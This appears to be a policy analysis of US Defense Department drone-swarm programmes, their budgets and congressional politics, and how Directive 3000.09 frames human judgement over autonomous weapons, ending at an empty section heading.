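Recognition software scores how well each object matches a type of target, and flags the object only if the score reaches a set confidence threshold. For example, in an area with 20 military lorries and 200 civilian ones, the software might flag 12 military lorries and 2 civilian ones at a threshold of 90%. At 70%, it might flag 18 military lorries and 20 civilian ones. The lower threshold finds 50% more military lorries, but more than half of the lorries it flags are civilian.

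Whoever moves the threshold decides how much risk to civilians is acceptable. "Dynamic operator control" suggests that the operator does this, but "in-field learning" could also mean that the software adjusts itself. Either way, an evaluator who had tested the drones at a 90% threshold would know little about the mistakes they make at 70%.

Officials listed "adaptive and emergent behaviors" among the features they wanted. Behaviour is emergent when many machines following simple rules produce a pattern that no programmer specified. It can help a swarm cope with surprises, but it also makes the swarm harder for a commander to predict. DefenseScoop noted that officials had not explicitly addressed how Swarm Forge would supply the missing doctrine.

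### Crucible

The office planned to test the swarms at quarterly field events called Crucible and to award contracts based partly on the results. It told applicants that AI tools might help review their proposals, but that people would make the final decisions on awards. In the passages DefenseScoop quotes, officials were less definite about human authority over strikes.

The office selected 25 companies for an event at Camp Blanding on 22–26 June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. The name "Crucible 2" suggests the organisers counted the January demonstration as the first.

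The Swarm Forge Crucible appears to have gone ahead. Lockheed Martin says on its website that its swarm software was "recently demonstrated" at the event in June and performed both offensive and defensive tasks. This is a single sentence from the manufacturer, without scores or a description of the test. No official results are publicly known as of early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether any swarm completed a mission from end to end, how often operators had to step in, or what the drones did when their recognition software was wrong.

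### The Drone Dominance Program

The Drone Dominance Program has a budget of $1.1 billion, eleven times the orchestrator's maximum prize money. So far, the department has used the program mostly to buy drones in large numbers. It is buying cheap one-way attack drones in four phases, each built around a competition called a "Gauntlet".

The first Gauntlet was due to begin on 18 February 2026 at Fort Benning, according to MyChesCo's *Pentagon Bets $1.1B on Drone Swarms as New Arsenal Race Accelerates*. Military operators would fly drones from 25 competing companies, and about $150 million in orders would follow. The trials covered striking targets 10 kilometres away and identifying targets in a town. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reported that the department had ordered 30,000 drones after this phase and planned to order 60,000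 more in September. The department wanted to cut the price of a drone from $5,000 to about $3,000 and intended to field more than 200,000 by 2027.

For the second phase, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying round in Michigan. Entrants in the main event had to bring 120 drones each and fly at night and in confined spaces. Bringing 120 working drones shows that a company can manufacture them, but not that the drones can cooperate. The department also describes the drones as "artificial intelligence-enabled", a term that would also cover a single drone that locks on to a vehicle without communicating with any other drone.

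Swarm Defense (2026), one of the competitors, says that only the third and fourth phases require one person to control several drones. The company quotes the rule as "more than one-to-one relationship between drone and operators", which an operator with two drones on autopilot might satisfy. Swarm Defense has a commercial interest in the rule because it sells software that it says lets one person control thousands of drones. It developed this software for light shows, mainly to stop the drones from colliding. A swarm also needs to avoid collisions, but doing so does not determine which drone attacks which target.

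Other entrants are preparing for the same requirement. The American manufacturer Powerus has joined with Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, to offer drones that one pilot can fly in groups, according to iPress.ua's *Пентагон зацікавлений в українських технологіях для керування роями ШІ-дронів* (2026). Powerus's president, Brett Velicovich, said the purpose was not to take the human out of the loop, but the department's published accounts of the programme do not mention human judgement.

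The most recent event, on 13 November 2026, tested reusable bomber drones from eight suppliers. Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* calls it Gauntlet 2.5, so the phases that require one person to control several drones had apparently not begun.

### Drone containers and ground vehicles

DIU has also asked for containers that can store, launch and manage many drones. UAS Vision's *Defense Innovation Unit Wants Containerised Autonomous Drone Delivery Systems* explains that soldiers often have to launch, recover and refit each drone by hand. Software that let one operator command a hundred drones would be of limited use if it took dozens of soldiers to launch them.

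The plainest statement about who decides to fire comes from RACER, a DARPA project on ground vehicles. In mid-October 2026, four of its robotic vehicles searched a range at Fort Knox as a team, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, which relays a DARPA blog post. An operator sent them to the area after a tip about a simulated threat. One scouted ahead and others followed to give cover. One then fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away, and the last came over a ridge to check the result. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that movement and detection were autonomous, but "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". Waiting for human approval adds little delay with four vehicles and one simulated shot, but the rule would be much harder to sustain if a hundred vehicles found targets at once.

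### Functions and human roles by programme

| Programme | Function made autonomous | Role left to the human | Source of the wording on the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Managing missions and communications; merging sensor reports into one track | Plans missions and works with the data on a screen; no wording on human judgement | ExecutiveGov, summarising the solicitation |
| ORIENT | Keeping drones connected when links are poor | No wording on human judgement | None in DefenseScoop's quotations from DIU |
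| Orchestrator challenge | Turning plain-language orders into machine tasks; later, "target-related awareness and sharing" | "Ethical decision maker" who understands what the system is doing and why | Donovan, in the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement |
| Swarm Forge, AI strategy | Not specified | No wording on human judgement | None in the department's release |
| Swarm Forge, solicitation | "End-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including "Find, Fix, Finish" | "Meaningful human command" with "minimal operator intervention" | The solicitation, as DefenseScoop quotes it |
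| Drone Dominance, phases I and II | No swarm function | Military operators fly the drones in the first phase; no wording on human judgement | MyChesCo |
| Drone Dominance, phases III and IV | Enough for one operator to control more than one drone | Controls several drones; no wording on human judgement | The programme's rule, as Swarm Defense quotes it |
| DARPA's RACER (ground vehicles) | Movement and detection | Approves every engagement | Gregory, as Tom's Hardware quotes him |

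## Offices, budgets and deliveries, from Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

Since 2023 the Pentagon has moved its main drone-buying effort from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It then put both under a third office, which is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM). The effort initially cost about $1 billion over two years, and the Pentagon has since requested $54.6 billion. Congress had not approved that request by early December 2026 and may never approve most of it.

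### Replicator's promise and deliveries

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She promised thousands of systems, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere, by August 2025. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them, and would help offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

In March 2024 Hicks put Replicator's cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), lists three amounts that add up to that sum: $300 million the department asked to move from other accounts, $200 million it received for fiscal 2024 and $500 million it requested for 2025. The real total was probably higher. Hicks and Sherman, a former Pentagon speechwriter, explain in their insiders' history, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026),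 that the department and Congress agreed to acknowledge less than the full amount for 2024 to avoid revealing what the department was buying.

By summer 2025 the department had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. This best-known figure for Replicator's shortfall comes from one former official, who spoke that August at Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank. Hicks and Sherman quote what appear to be the same remarks at more length. In their version, "hundreds" of systems had reached the forces, "thousands more" were on contract, and factories were still producing them when he left DIU in June, two months before the deadline.

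Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. That could be true even if only a few hundred had been delivered. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* contrasts such claims with the absence of the promised drones. Hicks and Sherman think the department may have reached its goal since then, but it has not published a count.

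The department's inspector general has also examined whether the first batch of systems met the needs of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Its report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), is dated 2 September, days after the two-year deadline. The whole report is classified, and the office has released no redacted version. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described an inspector general's investigation into these matters as "ongoing".

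Hicks and Sherman emphasise late budgets. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The department ran that whole year on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely repeats the previous year's spending. Replicator's planners had not expected to need extra money, but they had assumed that the regular budget process would work. Hicks and Sherman both helped to run the programme, so they have a reason to favour this explanation. They say that the programme was on track when they left in January 2025, and that if it later missed its goal, they don't know why.

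Two months after the launch, military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House hearing that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances, outside the normal budgeting rules. *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, blames unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks. It is weak evidence about Replicator, though, because the target it gives, hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones by 2028, is closer to that of the later Drone Dominance Program. Late funding is the best-documented cause, but nobody outside the department can say how many drones it delayed.

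Replicator widened the group of suppliers. By November 2024 the department had given contracts to more than 30 hardware and software companies, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

### DAWG and Special Operations Command

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator's attack drones and other autonomous craft had passed to DAWG, a new division under Special Operations Command, the headquarters for America's commando forces. Hicks and Sherman say the newspaper cited delays as one reason for the move. Hegseth had already given Replicator's second half, defence against small drones, to a separate body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. Some reports use the name "Defense Autonomous Working Group" for the same office as DAWG.

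DAWG focuses on larger attack drones, while the Drone Dominance Program buys smaller ones, according to a briefing by the Royal Australian Air Force. DAWG also tests software. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said DAWG staff were trying out "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies and giving the companies immediate feedback.

Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, described the office to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026. He cited Russia's Rubicon unit, which buys drones centrally, trains its own operators and develops new tactics, as an example of how much organisation matters. DAWG likewise has operators and engineers work side by side. "This model works," he wrote, adding that DAWG had shortened development times and used its money efficiently. *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (Marks, 2026) contains no delivery numbers, costs or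 test results to support this. Six weeks later, the administration asked Congress to increase DAWG's funding about 240-fold.

### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, and the request for fiscal 2027 is up to $54.6 billion. Both figures appear in the department's budget document for research, development, testing and evaluation, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

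About $1 billion of the request, less than 2%, is in the base budget that Congress handles every year. The other $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end a debate. The "nearly $54 billion" in many reports covers only the reconciliation part.

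Hurst gave three reasons for requesting the money this way: the department would have more freedom over when to commit it, the increase was meant to be a one-off, and the technology was changing quickly. DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in the annual budget. The committee has a point about drones, because attritable ones need regular replacement and all of them need upkeep and trained crews long after a one-off payment has been spent.

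The department has published no figure for how much of the money would go to swarm autonomy. Hurst said the $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means supplying forces under attack. An official told Task & Purpose, without giving a breakdown, that it covered "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, operations, maintenance and training. DAWG would spend more on these at first and less later, to keep factories running without building too many drones.

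The request therefore covers much more than swarm software. The orchestrator contest, the department's most direct attempt to buy such software, offers at most $100 million in prizes, less than 0.2% of the request. Drone contracts may include other software spending, so software's true share could be far larger. The $53.6 billion requested would buy almost 18 million one-way attack drones at the $3,000 the department hopes to pay for each, so much of the money is presumably for larger craft, crews and maintenance.

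For the same reason, "240 times as much" exaggerates the growth. DAWG's $225.9 million paid for one small office, while the new sum would bring together drone spending from across the department. In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for all autonomous systems. If the two categories roughly match, the new request is about four times the previous year's. If DAWG spent the money over all five years, spending would average $10.7 billion a year. That is still about twice the $5 billion a year that Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for in April 2025 in urging the Pentagon to expand Replicator.

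### Congress and the money

Neither chamber's reconciliation plan leaves much room for DAWG funding. On 22 July 2026 the House adopted a budget resolution that allows $60 billion for defence over ten years, compared with the $350 billion the administration wants, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate Budget Committee's version has the same limit, but the full Senate has not adopted a resolution. A reconciliation bill can't go ahead until both chambers adopt the same resolution.

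If Congress cut every item in proportion, DAWG would get about $9 billion from reconciliation. It might get much less, because the House proposal is mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

Senate appropriators have offered some of the money through the regular budget instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), includes an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request, DAWG would have $4 billion, about 7% of what the administration asked for but nearly 18 times its 2026 funding. The appropriators want the money to be "stable, sustainable, and predictable", which suggests that they object more to how the administration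 wants to pay for drones than to buying them.

The department is running on a continuing resolution, as it did under Replicator. The resolution keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11 December and bars new programmes and faster production. On 4 December negotiators were discussing another stopgap of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Unless they make an exception for DAWG, its regular budget will stay near the 2026 level for about half of the fiscal year.

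The elections of 3 November made Congress less likely to approve the large sum. Democrats won both chambers and take control on 3 January 2027, so Republicans have only until then to pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes. The administration wants a defence budget of about $1.5 trillion, but Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has called for a national security approach that does not need more than $1 trillion.

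Before the vote, Hegseth said that the department would push for at least $350 billion "regardless of what happens in the midterms". Hurst and other officials have acknowledged that some priorities may have to move into regular spending bills or wait until fiscal 2028. The department committed money from the 2025 reconciliation law quickly, obligating $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion by the end of fiscal 2026. An obligation is a binding promise to pay, so the equipment may not have been delivered yet. When Replicator had thousands of drones on contract, only hundreds had arrived.

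### DRPM-UxS and Project Agincourt

In mid-2026 Hegseth put the department's unmanned systems under one office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS). It oversees how the department develops, buys, fields and maintains them, according to Military Times. DAWG, DIU and the counter-drone task force all come under it. The office is likely to stay small. National Law Review expects most of the money and contracts to remain with the military services, while DRPM-UxS recommends how to divide investment and tries out new ways of buying.

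On 30 September Hegseth gave DRPM-UxS the job of preparing AUTOWARCOM and called the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. He put Owen West and Max Strasiser in charge for a year. West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, took leave from running DIU to become chief executive. Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who has spoken publicly about the orchestrator, became chief operating officer. The reporting line is not entirely clear. Military Times says DRPM-UxS reports to the deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg, while DefenseScoop reported in December that West and Strasiser answer directly to Hegseth.

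In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser set out how they want to buy drones. The Pentagon usually writes a detailed requirement, waits for a contractor to meet it and then buys the result in quantity. Under Agincourt, military units would instead try products alongside the engineers who make them. The Pentagon would then buy more of the systems that do well in competitions, exercises and combat, and drop the others, according to MeriTalk's report of the letter.

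Regional commanders would also choose their own mix of drones. A commander in the Pacific might want drones that can cross hundreds of miles of water, while one in Europe might prefer large numbers of short-range ones. This should give each commander more suitable equipment, but it means swarm software has to handle a wider variety of drones.

Paying for results is a sensible response to Replicator, whose managers announced a number of drones but never published how well they worked. The new approach depends on what counts as a good result, and the letter, as MeriTalk reports it, contains no measures of success. West and Strasiser also did not say when operational testing would begin. Combat is the most realistic of their three tests, but it produces results only after a unit has relied on the weapon in a fight.

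The services have begun to reorganise without waiting for AUTOWARCOM. Each will set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also put one official in charge of buying autonomous equipment and called for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028.

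### The November memo

On 30 November West and Strasiser sent the department's leaders a one-page memo with three deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported it on 2 December:

- By 4 December, their team would send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services to create career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, it would consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a military service.
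- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon would send President Trump its choice of commander.

The command is then to reach "initial operational capability", the point at which it can begin its work, by 1 October 2027. West and Strasiser wrote that the department had approved its mission, which includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", or making an enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. For example, an attacker that loses a $5,000 drone to a $500,000 interceptor still wins the exchange.

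They also prepared for the possibility that Congress does nothing. In that case, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### What the president can do alone

| Step | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Create the command | The president, who must notify Congress within 60 days | Planned for 1 October 2027 |
| Appoint a four-star commander | The president nominates; the Senate confirms | Pentagon's choice due by 7 January 2027 |
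| Give the command its own budget and buying powers | Probably Congress | Under negotiation in the annual defence bill |
| Provide the $1 billion in the base request | Congress, in a regular spending bill | Not enacted |
| Provide the other $53.6 billion | Congress, by reconciliation or in regular bills | Not enacted |

Reports disagree on whether creating the command requires new legislation. Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command must be authorised in law. National Law Review argues that the president can already create one under section 161 of Title 10, the part of US law that covers the armed forces, and points out that Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. This reading seems stronger because it cites a statute and a recent precedent. The accounts differ less on the command's special powers. Hegseth wants it to have budget and buying authority like that of Special Operations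 Command, which National Law Review thinks may need legislation.

Hegseth could fill part of the gap by delegating some of his own powers to the new commander, such as the power to approve certain purchases. He can't delegate powers he lacks or supply money that Congress has not provided, and a later secretary could revoke the delegation.

The Senate must also confirm the commander. If the Pentagon meets its 7 January deadline, the nomination will come just after Democrats take control of the chamber, with at least 55 seats including allied independents. Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, would then lead the hearings. Senators could ask about the command's budget or about who will approve its strikes.

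### Section 917

Congress had begun work on a similar command before Hegseth announced his. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. Section 917 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer. The committee describes the bill as "permitting" the command, so the department would not have to create it.

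Section 917 largely matches Hegseth's plan. According to National Law Review, the command would have its own budget line, components from each service, dedicated career fields and authority to run operational tests, which check whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The plans differ mainly in that the senators would give the command less power to buy equipment than Hegseth wants. Operational testing could be the more important power, because a command that both chooses the drones and tests them would be checking its own decisions.

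The House passed its own NDAA, which has no equivalent section, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A Senate attempt to begin debate on its bill had failed eight days earlier, by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Staff from the two armed services committees are now negotiating a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported on 2 December that the talks were in their final stage and that party leaders were considering combining the NDAA with a government funding bill.

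It is not publicly known whether the negotiators have kept Section 917. If the NDAA doesn't become law before 3 January 2027, the bill expires and Democratic committee leaders will start a new one. Section 917 would authorise a budget line, but funding it would take a separate appropriations bill.

### Would a new command deliver drones faster?

The best evidence for a stronger central office comes from the Navy. GAO interviewed about 200 defence officials for a classified report in March 2025 and released a public version, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), in June 2026. It found that the Navy needed to fix leadership and organisational problems in its work on robotic systems. According to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, these systems tended to be neglected when crewed ships and aircraft took priority. Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization,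 Iterative Approach* reported that the Navy agreed with the findings but had not fully carried out the recommendations more than a year later.

This is a reason to give someone responsibility for drones and the power to protect the drone budget, but it does not show that this person should be a four-star combatant commander. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that combatant commands normally operate forces, and that one built around buying equipment would need many new powers. He prefers the model of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops a system and then hands it to the services. That agency has a three-star head and its own large budget. Cancian thought it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to take over drone operations from all the services, because drone crews have to work closely with the troops around them.

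John Ferrari, a retired two-star general at the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, said of the officials who presented the plan on 14 October, "There's nobody on that stage that actually knows how to build anything like this". He added that they had set a direction and would leave a commander to build it. Both men spoke to Defense One, and The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* relayed their comments.

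Hegseth said at the same event that in two years AUTOWARCOM would still be learning, adapting and getting faster. West and Strasiser promised in their letter not to "replace one bureaucracy with another". Neither statement answers Cancian's question whether the command would mainly buy drones or fight with them. Hegseth said it would become the department's main buyer of autonomous technology, but Hurst said in April that the services would carry out many of DAWG's programmes. If both are right, a drone company may have to satisfy the command, the service that signs the contract and the regional commander who chooses the mix.

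A second doubt is whether the Pentagon needs new powers. Lawmakers worry that it hasn't used the flexible authorities they have given it in recent years, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Hicks and her colleagues ran Replicator partly to show Congress that the department could make full use of its existing powers. Replicator's record can support either side. The department ordered thousands of drones without a new command, but it apparently received most of them late, and passing regular budgets on time might have helped more than a reorganisation.

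### Staff, doctrine and oversight

Nobody has published a figure for how many people AUTOWARCOM would need. In its briefing on Replicator, the Congressional Research Service asked how many people it would take to operate thousands of drones, how much training they would need and which other jobs would go unfilled. The department's response so far is the new career fields in robotics, which would let people work with drones for years instead of learning to use them between other postings. Training the first of these specialists will take time, but the command is due to start work less than ten months after the services receive their instructions.

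Doctrine is also at an early stage, as the officials behind Swarm Forge acknowledged. West and Strasiser want it to emerge from use, with units serving as "incubators" for new methods, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. Frontline units often find the best tactics, but if each region buys different drones and develops its own methods, someone will have to turn those methods into shared rules before units from two regions can fight together.

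Members of Congress have complained since Replicator that they can't get enough information to judge the programmes. Spreading DAWG's money over five years would make judging them harder, because under an annual budget lawmakers can see what last year's money bought before they approve more. The Congressional Research Service noted that money not tied to a single year could suit Replicator but could also weaken Congress's control over spending. West and Strasiser accept that "the power of the purse demands strict stewardship", but they have not said what they will report to Congress.

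Smith has promised more public testimony from senior officials, a revived investigations subcommittee and scrutiny of contracts with private companies. One likely subject is Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced alongside AUTOWARCOM. Its leaders are SpaceX founder Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. They are to identify gaps in US capabilities and propose ways to fill them, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Musk and Luckey could benefit from the study's recommendations, because Anduril sells the Pentagon drones and swarm software and SpaceX was reportedly chosen for the orchestrator contest. The report is due on 28 January 2027, less than four weeks after the new Congress takes office.

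## What Directive 3000.09 means by human judgement

Whichever office buys the Pentagon's swarms will have to follow Directive 3000.09. The latest known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), though the White House has ordered an update and annual reviews. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the targets and sets one broad standard of human judgement for all of them. It does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people inside and outside the department believe it does.

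### Who selects the target

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

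Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous whether or not an operator supervises it. Supervision does not create a category between autonomous and semi-autonomous. A swarm that attacks unless somebody vetoes the attack is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if its maker advertises human supervision.

The definitions also use different tests, classing a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do and as semi-autonomous based on what people intend it to do. Anduril's Altius drones might meet both definitions if they can choose targets but their operators keep that decision for themselves. When deciding which weapons need senior approval, the department treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous only if it intends to use the autonomous mode. A weapon whose software could select targets may therefore count as semi-autonomous if nobody plans to use the software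 that way.

The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator". In 2023 the department dropped the word "human" but defined an operator as a person. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that there is no need to worry about "bots controlling bots". Swarm Forge is meant to include AI agents that assign roles to drones, but under this definition they can't count as operators. If an agent adds a target that no person has selected, the swarm has acted as an autonomous weapon.

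The department also reworded its definition of target selection, from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged (2012) to the "identification" of a target for engagement (2023). Unlike "determination", which describes a decision, "identification" could describe recognition software labelling a tank. The change probably has little effect, because a semi-autonomous weapon must still leave an operator in control of "the decision to select" targets.

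### Groups, types and classes

An operator can select several targets at once by choosing a "specific target group". The directive's examples are "a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of enemy tanks" and a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class or type of target, such as all tanks of one model, does not qualify.

This definition was new in 2023. The older directive used the term without defining it, which caused considerable confusion, according to Scharre. He considers the definition the new directive's most significant clarification because it affects how much a weapon can do by itself before it counts as autonomous.

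The definition sets no maximum number of targets, no maximum distance between them and no time after which a selection expires. An operator could select a formation of 50 vehicles with one click, and a swarm that destroyed all 50 would still count as semi-autonomous.

The directive also covers missiles that lock on to a target after launch. A pilot fires one towards an enemy aircraft, and it switches on its seeker near the aircraft's expected position. The missile finds the target by itself, but the directive counts it as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. The department did not say how high the probability must be.

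### What the standard requires

The department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre calls this phrase a centrepiece of the US position in international talks and notes that the department kept it unchanged in 2023.

Several more concrete duties support the standard:

- **Limits on the attack.** A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
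- **Interfaces.** Trained operators must be able to see which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. They also need clear feedback on its status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- **Explanations.** The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.
- **Training.** The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits, including what an enemy might do to it.
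- **Commanders.** Regional commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its design, its testing and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

The 2023 update to the directive added the limit on area. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive gives no figures for either limit, so a commander could in principle let a swarm operate for several hours across a whole valley.

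Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each strike. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". His Pentagon office rewrote the directive, so he is well placed to know what the drafters meant, but he also has a reason to defend their work. He adds that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Before the rewrite, many people inside the department believed that it banned them, while campaigners outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

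It is less clear whether someone must be able to call off a weapon after launch. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an online collection of AI policies, lists a requirement that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways. However, Horowitz describes a future missile that nobody can overrule after launch and sees no conflict with the policy.

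The text gives each side some support. The directive incorporates the department's five ethical principles for AI, one of which, "governable", covers the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read literally, that would rule out Horowitz's missile unless it could abort by itself. But "deployed systems" might instead mean that the department must be able to withdraw a faulty model from service. The difference matters more for a drone that circles for an hour than for a missile that hits within a minute, because the drone's operator has time to notice a problem.

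### Why "appropriate" has no fixed meaning

According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the directive's wording was deliberately loose because the right level of human judgement changes with a weapon's surroundings. Just Security's analysis adds that the right level also depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is to act and how the weapon might fail.

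The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, shows why one fixed rule for human judgement would be awkward. The Navy has used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Normally a person controls it directly. If more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can handle, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it fires by itself, because the crew does not have time to check each incoming missile. Horowitz finds human judgement both in the command decision to protect the ship this way and in the operator's decision to switch modes.

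The operator of a swarm searching a town for an hour has more time than a Phalanx crew to look at each target, and far more to check, because civilians live there. A standard that required only as much human judgement as the Phalanx crew can exercise would be much too weak there.

The department has a good reason not to fix a single level of judgement, but that reason does not explain why the directive sets no minimum. The directive could, for example, require an operator to confirm each target whenever there is a working link and enough time. That rule would not affect the Phalanx but would still apply to the swarm in the town.

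### When communications fail

The 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to prepare for degraded or lost communications. If that happened, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected.

The 2023 directive drops this rule. The paragraph that replaced it only exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. Scharre's notes on what he considers the most significant changes do not mention the deletion. Horowitz writes that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because jamming can disrupt remotely piloted ones, but he does not connect this to the dropped rule.

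The current directive still implies much of the old rule. A drone whose makers intend it to pick new targets when the enemy jams its link does not meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. But the older wording was more useful in practice. Engineers could tell from it what to build, and testers had an obvious experiment, which was to cut the link and see whether the drone attacked anything new. They now have to work out what to build and test from a definition that depends on what people intend the weapon to do.

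Two other passages in the 2023 text bear on lost links. Under one, a weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits must stop or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must stop unless it can still reach the target its operator chose within the permitted time and area.

The other passage, the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, requires that operators be able to stop an attack even "in the event of a weapon system failure". The glossary lists jamming among the causes of failure. Under a strict reading, a swarm that keeps choosing and attacking targets after jamming has cut off its operator is not operator-supervised. Its designers could come closest to meeting the definition by making the drones stop attacking when the link fails.

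Suppose an operator has selected four missile launchers as targets for a swarm of eight drones, with two drones assigned to each. The enemy then jams the operator's link, but the drones can still communicate with one another. One drone destroys the first launcher, and its partner switches to the second. Both versions allow this, because the operator had selected the second launcher too. If a fifth launcher appears, a semi-autonomous swarm must not attack it.

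Neither version covers a selection that the operator wants to withdraw. Suppose the operator learns, a minute after the jamming starts, that the fourth "launcher" is a decoy parked beside a clinic. The drones never receive the correction, so they attack an object that an authorised person selected, which satisfies both the 2012 rule and the current definition. A commander could reduce the risk by making each selection expire after ten minutes, but more drones would then crash or return without attacking. The directive leaves that choice to the people who design and command the swarm.

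### The scattered tank formation

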